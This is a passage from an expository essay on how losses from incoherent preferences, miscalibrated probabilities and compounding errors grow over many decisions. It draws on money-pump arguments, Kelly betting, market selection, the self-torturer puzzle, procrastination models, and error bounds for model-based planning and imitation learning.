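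An income also removes the limit on the loss in dollars. If the agent with $10,000 earns $1 between trades and pays $1 on each trade, all its income goes to the exploiter and its wealth stays at $10,000. It will have paid $10,000 after 10,000 trades and $1 million after a million trades.

### What the proportional law assumes

A loss of *λ* on every trade, for as long as the trading lasts, depends on several assumptions:

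- The agent's preferences stay fixed, so it pays as much on the thousandth round as on the first. An agent that changes its preferences after losing money is a different case.
- The agent considers each offer in isolation, ignoring both the offers to come and the trades it has already made.
- The exploiter never runs out of offers, and trading costs nothing.

The number of offers can be as large as one likes, but it must be finite. Gustafsson discusses an infinite series in which each trade gives the agent more money, but an agent that accepts every trade must return it all and pay a little extra. A perfectly coherent agent that looks only at the next offer would accept each one and end up with a loss, even though its *ε* is zero and it is ahead after any finite number of trades. Gustafsson answers that foresight prevents this, because an agent that expected to accept all the later trades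 would see that the first one leads to a loss and refuse it.

### Agents that see the pump coming

Foresight also stops the ordinary money pump. An academic who knows the dean's offers in advance can reason backward from the end. With contract B in hand, the academic would pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. The academic prefers C to that, and so accepts C, refuses to trade further, and loses only the first $20.

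Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) showed that a persistent exploiter can get around this by repeating an offer when the agent refuses it. But the argument works only if the agent trusts its own future rationality even after it has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed that weakness with the reordered sequence, in which the agent pays at the first offer and the price can exceed $1 million.

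A single payment of $1 million for a one-cent inconsistency is consistent with the *nε* limit, because the exploiter needs a list of 100,000,002 offers to obtain it. The first offer costs $1,000,000.02, and each later one costs one cent less than the one before. The cancelling argument still applies if *n* counts the offers on the list instead of the completed trades. The agent takes an offer only if it costs at most *w* more than the next one, and adding up these differences from the end of the list gives at most *nε*. Foresight therefore changes when the agent pays, but the most it can lose is still proportional to the length of the sequence.

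This version requires strong assumptions about the agent. It must still be willing to pay one cent more to get B instead of C when either would leave it $500,000 poorer. It must also believe that the exploiter would go through the whole list if necessary, which would take more than three years at one offer per second. The argument proves that cyclic preferences are exploitable in principle, but few exploiters could make the threat believable.

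Memory is a simpler defense. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on a pizza. This person knows that someone is trying to pump them, so they refuse the trade, even if they prefer the topping on offer to the one they have.

One such rule is never to return to an item with less money than when one last held it. The postcard collector would pay 5 cents for B and 4 for C, then refuse to go back to A. It would have paid 9 cents for a card worth 5 cents more than A according to *u*, so it would have overpaid by 4 cents, and the exploiter could get nothing more. In general, with *m* items, an agent that follows this rule overpays by at most (*m* − 1)*ε*. Whenever the agent returns to an item, it has at least as much money as when it last held that item, so one can leave the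 detour out of the calculation. The remaining route visits each item at most once, so it contains at most *m* − 1 trades.

Gustafsson thinks such refusals are irrational because, once the agent has given up A, the lost chance to keep it for free is a sunk cost that the agent should ignore. The rule also fails against the reordered sequence, because the exploiter asks for money before the agent has any history to remember. To resist that, the agent would need to plan to decline every offer and then stick to the plan against its later preferences, which philosophers call resolute choice. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. Gustafsson goes further and argues that acting against one's preferences is irrational. If the agent changes its preferences instead, he thinks it concedes that the old ones were at fault.

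These objections concern whether the agent is rational, but the agent keeps its money whether or not it is rational. Gustafsson cites a finding by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig that people do not let themselves be money-pumped continuously, and says it doesn't worry him because he is defending the argument, not the pump as a way of making money. But the finding matters for estimating losses, because it suggests that the exploiter of a real person usually gets a few rounds at most.

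In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) give a more general reason to doubt that incoherence must lead to exploitation. They define invulnerability to money pumps, add a requirement called maximal opportunism, and show that behavior can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to recover choices that fit a single ranking of the options. So a thoroughly inconsistent agent can still be invulnerable to money pumps if its choices depend on the situation in the right way.

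Memory protects the agent less, however, as the range of goods grows. At 2 cents per trade, the ceiling (*m* − 1)*ε* is 4 cents for three postcards but $200 for 10,001 different items, which is as much as an agent without memory could lose in 10,000 trades. If an exploiter can always find something new to trade, the agent's memory may never stop the losses.

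## Miscalibration: how the loss depends on who chooses the bets

A coherent agent can also lose money, as the miscalibrated rain forecaster did. Its long-run loss depends heavily on who chooses the bets.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.52 each time, independently of the past, and an agent always assigns it 0.50, an error *δ* of 0.02. The agent makes 10,000 decisions, each about a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If the ticket prices arrive at random, the error costs the agent about $2 in total. An informed exploiter who makes the same small bet every time can expect to win about $200. One who reinvests the winnings can typically multiply its money about 3,000-fold, provided the agent keeps covering the bets.

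### Prices that arrive at random

In the first case, someone offers the agent a ticket at a random price, with every price between zero and $1 equally likely. The agent buys if the price is below 50 cents, but it would pay up to 52 cents if it knew the true probability. So the error changes its choice only when the price falls between 50 and 52 cents, which happens about 200 times in 10,000. Each time, the agent turns down a ticket worth 52 cents on average and misses a gain of between zero and 2 cents. The missed gain averages one cent, so the total loss is about $2.

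In symbols, if *q* is the agent's probability, *p* the true one and *t* the price, the expected cost per decision is

∫ (*p* − *t*) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*, which equals (*p* − *q*)²/2 = *δ*²/2.

Halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter, because mistakes become half as common and half as expensive.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows that many real decisions have the same structure as buying a ticket. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, her payoff is −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, her payoff is −2 with the umbrella and 0 without it. Taking the umbrella is like paying $2 for a ticket that pays $5 if it rains, so she should take it if her probability of rain is above 2/5. An error that leaves her probability on the correct side of 2/5 causes no loss.

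Every choice between two options that depends on a single event has a threshold *t* of this kind and a stake. An agent that doesn't know which decisions it will face can average over them. Let *m*(*t*) be the density of decisions with threshold *t*, multiplied by their average stake. The expected loss from the error is then the integral of (*p* − *t*)*m*(*t*) from *q* to *p*. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible derivation of this formula.

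The formula comes from a theorem that Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). The theorem concerns proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts in a way that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Each such rule corresponds to some weighting *m* of the thresholds. Equal weights give the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

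The $2 figure therefore depends on how widely the thresholds are spread. If the prices fell evenly between 45 and 55 cents, ten times as many would land in the gap, and the cost would be $20. If every ticket cost 51 cents, the agent would wrongly decline all of them and miss $100, but at 60 cents it would make no mistakes. An agent that faces nearly the same decision thousands of times could be in any of these positions, so the average over all thresholds may be a poor guide to its loss.

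Levinstein also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the event. The formula would not apply to someone deciding whether to bribe a boss for a promotion, because the bribe changes the probability of getting it.

### Ordinary decisions and the case for being less incoherent

The same averaging gives the loss from incoherence when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose the agent with election forecasts of 0.50 and 0.55 can buy, for each outcome, a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome occurs, and the two prices are set separately at random. Its average loss, compared with knowing the result in advance, is half the sum of its two Brier scores. Lowering both forecasts by 0.025 makes them coherent and reduces this loss by (0.025² + 0.025²)/2 dollars, or a sixteenth of a cent, whoever wins. Over 5,000 pairs of decisions that comes to about $3, whereas an exploiter who set the prices could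 take $250.

The two amounts suggest different answers to why an agent that can never be fully coherent should try to be less incoherent, a question Julia Staffel raised in *Unsettled Thoughts*. Part of her answer is that moving towards coherence can shrink the sure loss from a Dutch book. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, replies that this loss is a poor measure of practical value. Probabilities are useful because they lead to good actions, and a smaller sure loss does not always mean better actions.

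Konek's main example is Joshua, who knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2. He assigns 0.2 to heads but also 0.2 to tails. An exploiter can buy a $1 ticket on each side from him for 40 cents in total and collect $1, so Joshua is sure to lose 60 cents. The nearest coherent probabilities, by squared distance, are 0.5 and 0.5. If Joshua moves halfway there, to 0.35 for each side, the sure loss falls to 30 cents. It also falls to 30 cents if he instead moves halfway to the true probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, by keeping heads at 0.2 and raising tails to 0.5.

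The two repairs are not equally useful. Konek has Joshua choose between two options:

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff at the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is better whenever the probability of heads is below 1/3. If Joshua decides by his probability for heads, he chooses G at 0.2 but switches to F if he raises it to 0.35, so moving towards the nearest coherent probabilities costs him 0.8 on average. If he decides by his probability for tails, he chooses G only when it is above 2/3. Moving it towards 0.8 eventually takes it past 2/3, but moving it towards 0.5 never can.

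An agent can even be better off incoherent. In Konek's example, Joshua assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.794 to the two outcomes of a coin toss, which leaves him open to a Dutch book that loses him 0.6 cents. Yet in every choice between two options that depends on this coin, these probabilities do at least as well on average as the coherent 0.5 and 0.5, and in some choices they do better.

Konek's measure, guidance value, is the average loss across ordinary two-option decisions. By Schervish's theorem, this average is a proper scoring rule. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower average loss however events turn out. The election forecasts are a small example of this. This result gives an agent a reason to become less incoherent even if it will never meet an exploiter.

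The argument has some gaps, most of which Konek points out. If different scoring rules measure accuracy and guidance value, a small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both only if the rules are similar enough in a precise sense. Konek does not defend the assumption that they are. The logarithmic and spherical rules, both standard, are too different for an agent that gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation. Konek also proves the guarantee only for agents with opinions about a single claim and its negation. Finally, the average describes one upcoming decision, and the mix of likely decisions may differ for the next one.

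Konek's objection is convincing for everyday choices, where the thresholds are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. It is less convincing when another party chooses the thresholds. Joshua's 60 cents is then a real loss, and he could lose that much on every toss.

### An exploiter who names the price

An exploiter who knows that the true probability is 0.52 will buy a $1 ticket from the agent for 50 cents every time, instead of offering random prices, because the agent thinks 50 cents is fair. On average, the agent loses *δ*, or 2 cents, per bet and $200 over 10,000 bets.

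That is a hundred times the cost with random prices. The cost is 50 times higher because every decision falls in the gap, compared with one in 50 when prices are random. It then doubles because every trade is at 50 cents, the end of the gap where the mistake costs the full 2 cents.

The exploiter costs the agent 2/*δ* times as much as random prices do, so the ratio grows as the error shrinks. An error of 0.002 would cost the agent 2 cents in total with random prices, but $20 against the exploiter. Making an agent more accurate therefore reduces its losses much faster in ordinary decisions than against a well-informed opponent.

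The exploiter's total winnings have a standard deviation of about $50, so bad luck would leave it behind at the end of only about one run in 30,000. But the exploiter needs to know that the event is more likely than the agent thinks, which can take thousands of observations to establish.

### An exploiter who reinvests

So far the exploiter has bought one ticket at a time however much it has won. Suppose it instead stakes a fixed share *f* of its capital on every bet. A 50-cent ticket that pays $1 doubles the money spent on it, so each bet multiplies the exploiter's capital by 1 + *f* with probability 0.52 and by 1 − *f* with probability 0.48. Over a long run, the capital grows at the average of the logarithm,

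0.52 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.48 ln(1 − *f*).

This is largest at *f* = 0.04, where it equals 0.0008. Staking the share that maximizes this growth rate is the Kelly rule, which Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace to a 1956 paper by Kelly. For a general price *q* and true probability *p*, the best growth rate is the relative entropy,

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

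For small errors, *D* is about *δ*²/[2*q*(1 − *q*)], which is 2*δ*² when *q* is one half. In the example, the capital doubles about every 870 bets. After 10,000 bets with the expected 5,200 wins, it has grown by a factor of *e*⁸, or about 3,000.

The growth rate depends on the square of the error, just as the cost with random prices does. *D* is the same integral as before, with the weighting *m*(*t*) = 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which generates the logarithmic scoring rule. Each step is tiny because the error is squared, but the steps compound. The table shows how the three results change with the error over 10,000 decisions by an agent that says 0.50 when the true probability is 0.50 + *δ*.

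| Error *δ* | Total cost with random prices | Expected loss to an exploiter buying one $1 ticket each time | Typical growth of a reinvesting exploiter's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Half a cent | $10 | 1.02-fold |
| 0.01 | 50 cents | $100 | 7.4-fold |
| 0.02 | $2 | $200 | 3,000-fold |
| 0.04 | $8 | $400 | 80 trillion-fold |

With an error of 0.001, compounding doesn't matter over 10,000 bets, and doubling the capital would take about 350,000 bets. With an error of 0.04, no agent could cover all 10,000 bets.

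Reinvesting is also riskier. The standard deviation of the number of wins in 10,000 bets is 50, and 50 fewer wins than expected would reduce the 3,000-fold growth to 55-fold. About 2 percent of runs end with less money than they started with. An exploiter that bets too much, say 10 percent of its capital each time instead of 4 percent, has a negative growth rate and will typically have lost almost everything after 10,000 bets, even though every bet was in its favor.

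To compare this with the $200, suppose the exploiter starts with $12.50. Four percent of that is 50 cents, so its first bet is the same single ticket. If it never raises its stake, it can expect to finish with $212.50. If it reinvests, it typically finishes with about $37,000, and by then it is staking $1,500 at a time. In both cases it earns an average of 4 cents per dollar staked. The agent's error doesn't get worse, so its losses grow exponentially under reinvestment only because the stakes do.

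The losses grow exponentially only if the agent accepts those stakes. An agent with $10,000 that did so would typically be broke after about 8,400 bets, but one that refused to sell more than one ticket at a time would lose about $200, whatever the exploiter did with its winnings. A limit on stakes turns exponential losses back into proportional ones without making the agent more accurate.

With Kelly betting, the exploiter's capital also grows faster when the probabilities are near zero, even if the error is the same size. Suppose the agent says 0.01 and the truth is 0.03. The error is still 0.02, so the cost with random prices and the loss per $1 ticket are the same as before. But the exploiter now pays one cent for a ticket worth three, and its capital grows 16 times as fast, doubling about every 53 bets. An agent that underestimates rare events may have a good Brier score and still be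 very profitable to bet against.

### Betting as a test of calibration

Statisticians use the same bets, with imaginary money, to test whether a forecaster is calibrated. If the true probability is 0.50, each bet at 50 cents leaves the bettor's capital unchanged on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the capital does reach that value, the tester can reject the claim of calibration at the usual 5 percent level. In the running example, reaching it takes roughly 3,700 bets.

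The imaginary capital is an example of an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true (Ramdas and Wang, 2025, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). Its main advantage is that the tester can look at the results at any time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. A standard test is no longer valid if she stops early because of what she saw. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out. A bettor who reinvests can stop as soon as the capital is large enough.

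How much a bettor can win depends on what the bettor knows. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.52 on half the days and 0.48 on the other half, and the agent says 0.50 every day. The agent is calibrated overall, because the event happens half the time, so a bettor who can't tell the two kinds of day apart can't profit. A bettor who can tell them apart bets on the event on the 0.52 days and against it on the 0.48 days, and earns the full growth rate of 0.0008 per bet.

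Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, used this idea to audit quantile forecasts, such as a level that sales should stay below on 70 percent of days. The auditor bets on whether each result will fall below the forecast, and an algorithm learns from past results which of the features the auditor can observe are worth betting on. They tested Chronos-2, a popular forecasting model, on sales data from a chain of stores. Auditors who looked only at the overall hit rate seldom detected miscalibration in the middle quantiles, but auditors who also knew which days had promotions and which were Saturdays found clear miscalibration. A supplier with a promotions calendar could presumably have exploited an error that looked like noise to anyone without one.

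Some monitoring methods ignore steady errors by design. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that testing a stable model every day at the 5 percent level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. Farran's alternative, PITMonitor, records where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution and bets that the pattern has changed. Because the date of any change is unknown, it divides its starting capital among all possible dates. The chance of a false alarm stays below 5 percent however long the monitoring lasts. In simulations, PITMonitor's detection rates were competitive with the best existing methods, though it took much longer to react when a change affected only some inputs.

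PITMonitor raises an alarm only if calibration changes. It would not flag a model that has always assigned a probability of 0.50 to events with a probability of 0.52, although an exploiter could take $200 from that model every 10,000 decisions. Detecting that error requires betting against the forecasts themselves, as the tests by Arnold and colleagues do. Researchers have also built forecasters from which no such bettor can profit in the long run.

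### Losing wealth to better forecasters

An agent can lose its wealth exponentially even if nobody knows about its error. Suppose, for example, that two traders spend all their money every round on two kinds of ticket. The first kind pays $1 if an event happens, and the second pays $1 if it doesn't. Each trader divides its money according to its own probabilities, so the better forecaster spends 52 percent on the first kind and 48 percent on the second, while the worse one spends half on each.

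Both traders pay the same prices, so the prices cancel in the ratio of their wealth. Each round multiplies the ratio of the worse forecaster's wealth to the better one's by 0.50/0.52 if the event happens and by 0.50/0.48 if it doesn't. The logarithm of this factor averages −0.0008 per round, the negative of the Kelly growth rate. If the traders start with equal wealth, the worse forecaster will typically hold about one three-thousandth of the total after 10,000 rounds.

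Economists call this market selection. In 1992, Blume and Easley proved a general version, in which a single trader with the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything and prices come to reflect only that trader's beliefs. But accurate beliefs did not ensure a high growth rate, since a trader with correct beliefs could still bet too much. Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that inaccurate traders could survive in that model if nobody used the growth-maximizing rule.

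Sandroni then let traders decide how much to save. Among traders who are equally patient, meaning that they discount future consumption at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are driven out of the market. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this result to any economy with bounded total resources and complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible future. In such an economy, traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

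Blume and Easley explain why with an infinite run. A trader that believes in a constant probability of 0.50 is certain that the event will happen half the time in the long run. It therefore sees no value in claims on futures where the event happens 52 percent of the time, and sells them to pay for more consumption in the futures it expects. The actual future is one of those whose claims it sold. Each sale looks like a good deal to the trader, so it never feels exploited.

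*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) proves a similar result for markets in which people bet on forecasts. As long as some participants predict correctly, those who predict incorrectly eventually have almost no influence on the combined forecast.

### When worse forecasters keep their wealth

When errors are small, even a slight departure from equal patience can outweigh them. Suppose the better forecaster saves 99 percent of its wealth each round and the worse one saves 99.1 percent. The extra saving raises the worse forecaster's relative wealth by about 0.001 per round, more than the 0.0008 it loses through its error, so it ends up with nearly all the wealth. An error of two percentage points is therefore easier to make up for than the 3,000-fold figure suggests.

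Blume and Easley describe a similar case in incomplete markets, where irrationally optimistic traders push up an asset's price. Traders with correct beliefs may respond by saving less and consuming more now. Their share of wealth can eventually vanish, even though they have done nothing wrong by their own standards. Changes in a trader's share of wealth therefore don't always reflect the quality of their decisions or forecasts.

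Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that the result holds if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how much people dislike proportional risks) is bounded, but that it can't extend much further. Blume and Easley later found that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still lose its wealth.

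Information can also change the outcome. In one model covered by Blume and Easley's survey, informed traders have to pay for their information, and uninformed traders survive. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* considers traders who adjust their beliefs towards the market consensus, which can let different opinions persist. Without this adjustment, selection leaves only the most accurate trader, and the market loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases.

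An agent also loses its share only to a more accurate trader. If every other trader gave the event a probability of 0.49, the agent that said 0.50 would end up with all the wealth. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1950 compared markets to a race: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors ...". The 3,000-fold loss requires an agent that keeps betting everything it owns and a competitor who knows the true probability is 0.52, or at least comes closer to it than the agent does.

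## Errors that carry over from one decision to the next

Most of the losses described so far required someone to trade or bet with the agent. An agent can also do itself increasing harm on its own if each decision determines its starting point for the next. In a money pump, where the trades are unconnected, errors of at most *ε* per trade lose the agent at most *nε* over *n* trades. The total can grow faster when an early error makes later errors larger or keeps causing losses until the end of the run.

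### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that applies an electric current to his body. In the 1994 reprint, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week, the man can turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it alone. Taking every payment would bring him $10 million in about 19 years, but he can never turn the dial back down. He may try out different settings each week before deciding. He can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, so he always seems to have a good reason to take the money. But settings that are far apart feel different, and if he carries on, he will eventually be in so much pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

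Quinn doesn't put a price on the pain, but an invented price shows how fast the loss can grow. Suppose that living at setting *k* is as bad for the man as losing 20*k*² dollars. After *k* steps he is then better off than at the start by

10,000*k* − 20*k*² = 1,250,000 − 20(*k* − 250)² dollars.

He would do best to stop at setting 250, where he is $1.25 million ahead. At 500 he has gained nothing, and at 1,000 he is $10 million worse off than when he began. His loss relative to stopping at 250 grows with the square of the number of steps past that point, because the harm he overlooks at each step rises from $20 at the first to almost $40,000 at the last.

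Philosophers disagree about where his reasoning goes wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, break the puzzle into three claims:

- Faced with any single step in isolation, the self-torturer would take the money.
- At some setting, the self-torturer would pay to go back to the start.
- These preferences are not irrational, separately or together.

The three claims together are incompatible with standard decision theory, because the preferences form a cycle that no utility function fits. Defenders of the theory usually reject the third claim, but then have to explain what is wrong with preferences that look so ordinary.

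In a reply that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy trace the problem to the assumption that neighboring settings feel the same. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. The lowest and highest settings get different descriptions, so somewhere between them two neighbors must differ in how often they get each description. One might be called "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. The self-torturer should take this as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average. At some point the money no longer makes up for the extra pain, as happens after setting 250 in the example.

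Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how the pain feels now, not how she would describe it on other occasions. They also give a case in which every choice is identical, so there is no tipping point. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker may think each cigarette worth the risk, but a lifetime of smoking not worth the near certainty of cancer. A defender of standard theory can still answer that the smoker is making a mistake. If each cigarette's pleasure outweighs its risk, then so does a lifetime's, because the pleasures add up in full while the total risk is slightly less than the sum of the individual risks. But on this answer, the smoker's only rational options are to smoke all the cigarettes or none.

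Tenenbaum and Raffman keep all three claims and reject the standard theory's ban on cycles. In their view, the self-torturer has a vague project, one with no definite point of completion, such as living a life reasonably free of pain. No single turn of the dial ruins this project, but turning it every week does. Anyone with this project must therefore stop at some setting, even though there is no particular setting at which they must stop.

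Quinn himself rejects a different assumption, that a rational agent always takes the option it currently prefers. He thinks the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) finds both this kind of answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that the puzzle is a case of the sorites paradox, in which adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. If so, the faulty premise is that one more step makes no difference, and the puzzle is no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

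The size of the loss depends less on who is right than on whether the self-torturer stops at all. In the example, a man who stops at 300 instead of 250 is only $50,000 worse off, while one who never stops is $11.25 million worse off.

### Putting off a task

A procrastinator also makes many decisions that each seem reasonable at the time. In 1991 the economist George Akerlof described needing to mail a package and deciding every day to do it the next day. He sent it months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren retell the story in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) and attribute the delay to present bias, a tendency to give immediate costs more weight than later ones.

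Suppose mailing the package takes $100 worth of effort, and each day without its contents costs the recipient $4, which the agent counts as its own loss. The agent multiplies immediate costs by 1.05. Mailing the package today therefore seems to cost $105, while mailing it tomorrow seems to cost $104, including $4 for the delay. So the agent waits, and the next day it faces the same comparison and waits again. After 100 days, the delay has cost $400.

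The agent's preferences are incoherent over time. On Monday it would rather mail the package on Tuesday than on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it prefers Wednesday. The total loss still grows only in proportion to the number of days of delay, because each day adds the same amount.

Kleinberg and Oren make the loss much larger by letting the task itself become more expensive. Suppose there is no daily charge, but the cost of a $100 task grows by 4 percent a day. Doing the task today seems to cost $105, and doing it tomorrow will cost $104, so the agent waits. The agent faces the same comparison each day, with all the amounts 4 percent larger than the day before. After 100 days the task costs about $5,050, and after another 100 days it would cost about $255,000.

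The agent's bias hasn't changed, but the agent loses more each day because it loses 4 percent of the current cost, which keeps growing, much as the reinvesting exploiter's stakes did.

If the effort grew slightly faster, by 6 percent a day, waiting would seem worse than acting, so the agent would do the task immediately and avoid the loss. The loss is largest when the effort grows by just under 5 percent a day. At 4.9 percent, the task would take about 120 times as much effort after 100 days.

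The bias also limits how fast the remaining cost can grow. Let *d* be the true cost of the cheapest way to finish from the agent's current position, and *d*′ the same cost after its next step. With a bias of *b*, later costs count for 1/*b* of their true value compared with immediate ones. The cheapest way to finish therefore seems to cost at most *d*, while finishing by way of the step the agent takes seems to cost at least *d*′/*b*. The agent would not take that step if it seemed more costly, so *d*′ is at most *bd*. With *b* = 1.05, the remaining cost can grow by at most 5 percent per step, or about 132-fold in 100 steps.

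Few tasks come close to this limit. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of states with a cost for each move. They prove that any large network in which the agent's cost is exponentially higher than necessary must contain a long version of Akerlof's problem, in which each of many states offers its own way to finish and a way to put finishing off. The 50-fold loss is exact for the agent in the example, but exponential growth is a worst case for tasks in general.

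Kleinberg and Oren's agents are also naive, meaning they don't expect to be biased tomorrow. Suppose instead that the agent knows about its bias and must finish by day 100. On day 99 it would wait, since one more day adds only 4 percent. On day 98 it knows that waiting would mean finishing on day 100, which adds 8.16 percent, so it would act. By the same reasoning, it would wait on odd-numbered days and act on even-numbered ones. It therefore does the task on day 0 and loses nothing. If the deadline were day 99, it would finish on day 1 and lose 4 percent.

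A naive agent can benefit from an earlier deadline. A deadline on day 10 would limit the extra cost in the example to 48 percent. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with a much stronger bias, who discounts future effort and rewards by half. The student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one project and 9 with both, and completing the course is worth 16. The student plans to do both projects in the last week, but then the effort of 9 outweighs a reward that feels like 8, and the student drops out, having wasted 2 units. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student does one project in each of the last two weeks and finishes the course with 9 units of effort.

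### Planning with a slightly wrong model

A coherent agent can have a similar problem if its model of the world is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of reward after each decision and uses a model to predict how its actions will change its situation. Suppose also that, in any situation, the model puts at most a share *ε* of the probability on the wrong next situations.

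To predict further ahead, the agent applies the model to its own earlier predictions, so the errors accumulate. After *t* steps, up to *tε* of the probability can be in the wrong place. The reward at that point is at most 1, so the predicted reward is off by at most *tε*. Adding up the errors for all *n* rewards gives

0 + *ε* + 2*ε* + … + (*n* − 1)*ε* = *εn*(*n* − 1)/2.

This result is one form of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). With *ε* = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the predicted total can be wrong by 4.95 units. If every reward estimate were also off by 0.001, that would add only 0.1 units, because an error in one reward doesn't affect the others.

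The survey gives this squared growth as the reason some researchers run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. At ten steps, the same *ε* causes an error of at most 0.045 units.

Squared growth can't continue indefinitely. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual derivation eventually puts more than all of the probability in the wrong place. In the example, this happens after 1,000 steps. They instead follow the share of probability that is still in the right place. At worst, each step multiplies this share by 1 − *ε*, so the error at step *t* is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵗ*. The total is then at most

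*n* − [1 − (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*]/*ε*.

For 100 decisions, Lobel and Parr's formula gives 4.79 units, close to the earlier figure. For 10,000 decisions, it gives 9,000 units, while the squared formula gives 49,995, about five times the total reward available. The error grows roughly with the square of *n* while *n* is well below 1/*ε*, which is 1,000 decisions here. After that, growth becomes closer to linear, until each further decision adds about one unit, the most that can be at stake in it.

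Lobel and Parr also show that the error can be this large. In their example, one situation gives a reward of 1 unit per decision, the other gives none, and an agent in either one stays there forever. The agent's model wrongly includes a chance *ε* of slipping from the good situation to the bad one at each step, so it undervalues the good situation by exactly the amount in the formula. This is a worst case, because every error moves the prediction permanently from the best possible reward to the worst. A model that confuses situations with similar rewards would do much less harm.

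These figures are prediction errors, which cause an agent a loss only if they change its choice. If the model undervalues every plan by the same amount, the agent still chooses the best one. But if the model undervalues the best plan and overvalues another, the agent may choose the worse plan and lose up to twice the prediction error. Over 100 decisions, that maximum is about 9.6 units.

The growth is slower when the only reward comes at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates a plan and then judges the final result on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation adds an error of at most *nε*, and never more than 1. For 100 decisions this limit is 0.1, because the accumulated error affects one reward instead of a hundred. An agent that predicts the final reward directly, without simulating the steps, can lose at most twice its prediction error, however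 many steps there are, though accurate predictions may be harder to make for a long plan.

### Copying an expert

Errors can also accumulate when an agent learns by copying someone else. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a human player. It predicts the player's steering well on recordings it hasn't seen, yet it soon drives off the road. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road, where the view is slightly unfamiliar. The program is then more likely to make another error, which takes the car to the edge, where the program has learned very little because the player almost never drove there.

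Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability *ε* at each decision, as long as it is in situations that the expert would reach. It is in such situations until its first mistake, so the chance that the first mistake happens at decision *t* is at most *ε*. At worst, the program then loses one unit on that decision and on every later one, or *n* − *t* + 1 units. Adding up all the possible times for the first mistake gives

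*ε*[*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1] = *εn*(*n* + 1)/2.

With *ε* = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the program loses about 5 units. If it made no further errors after a mistake, it would lose only 0.1 units.

The limit Ross and Bagnell proved is *εn*², or 10 units, because their *ε* is an average over the run, and the program might make all its mistakes at the first decision, where each one ruins the whole run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this limit.

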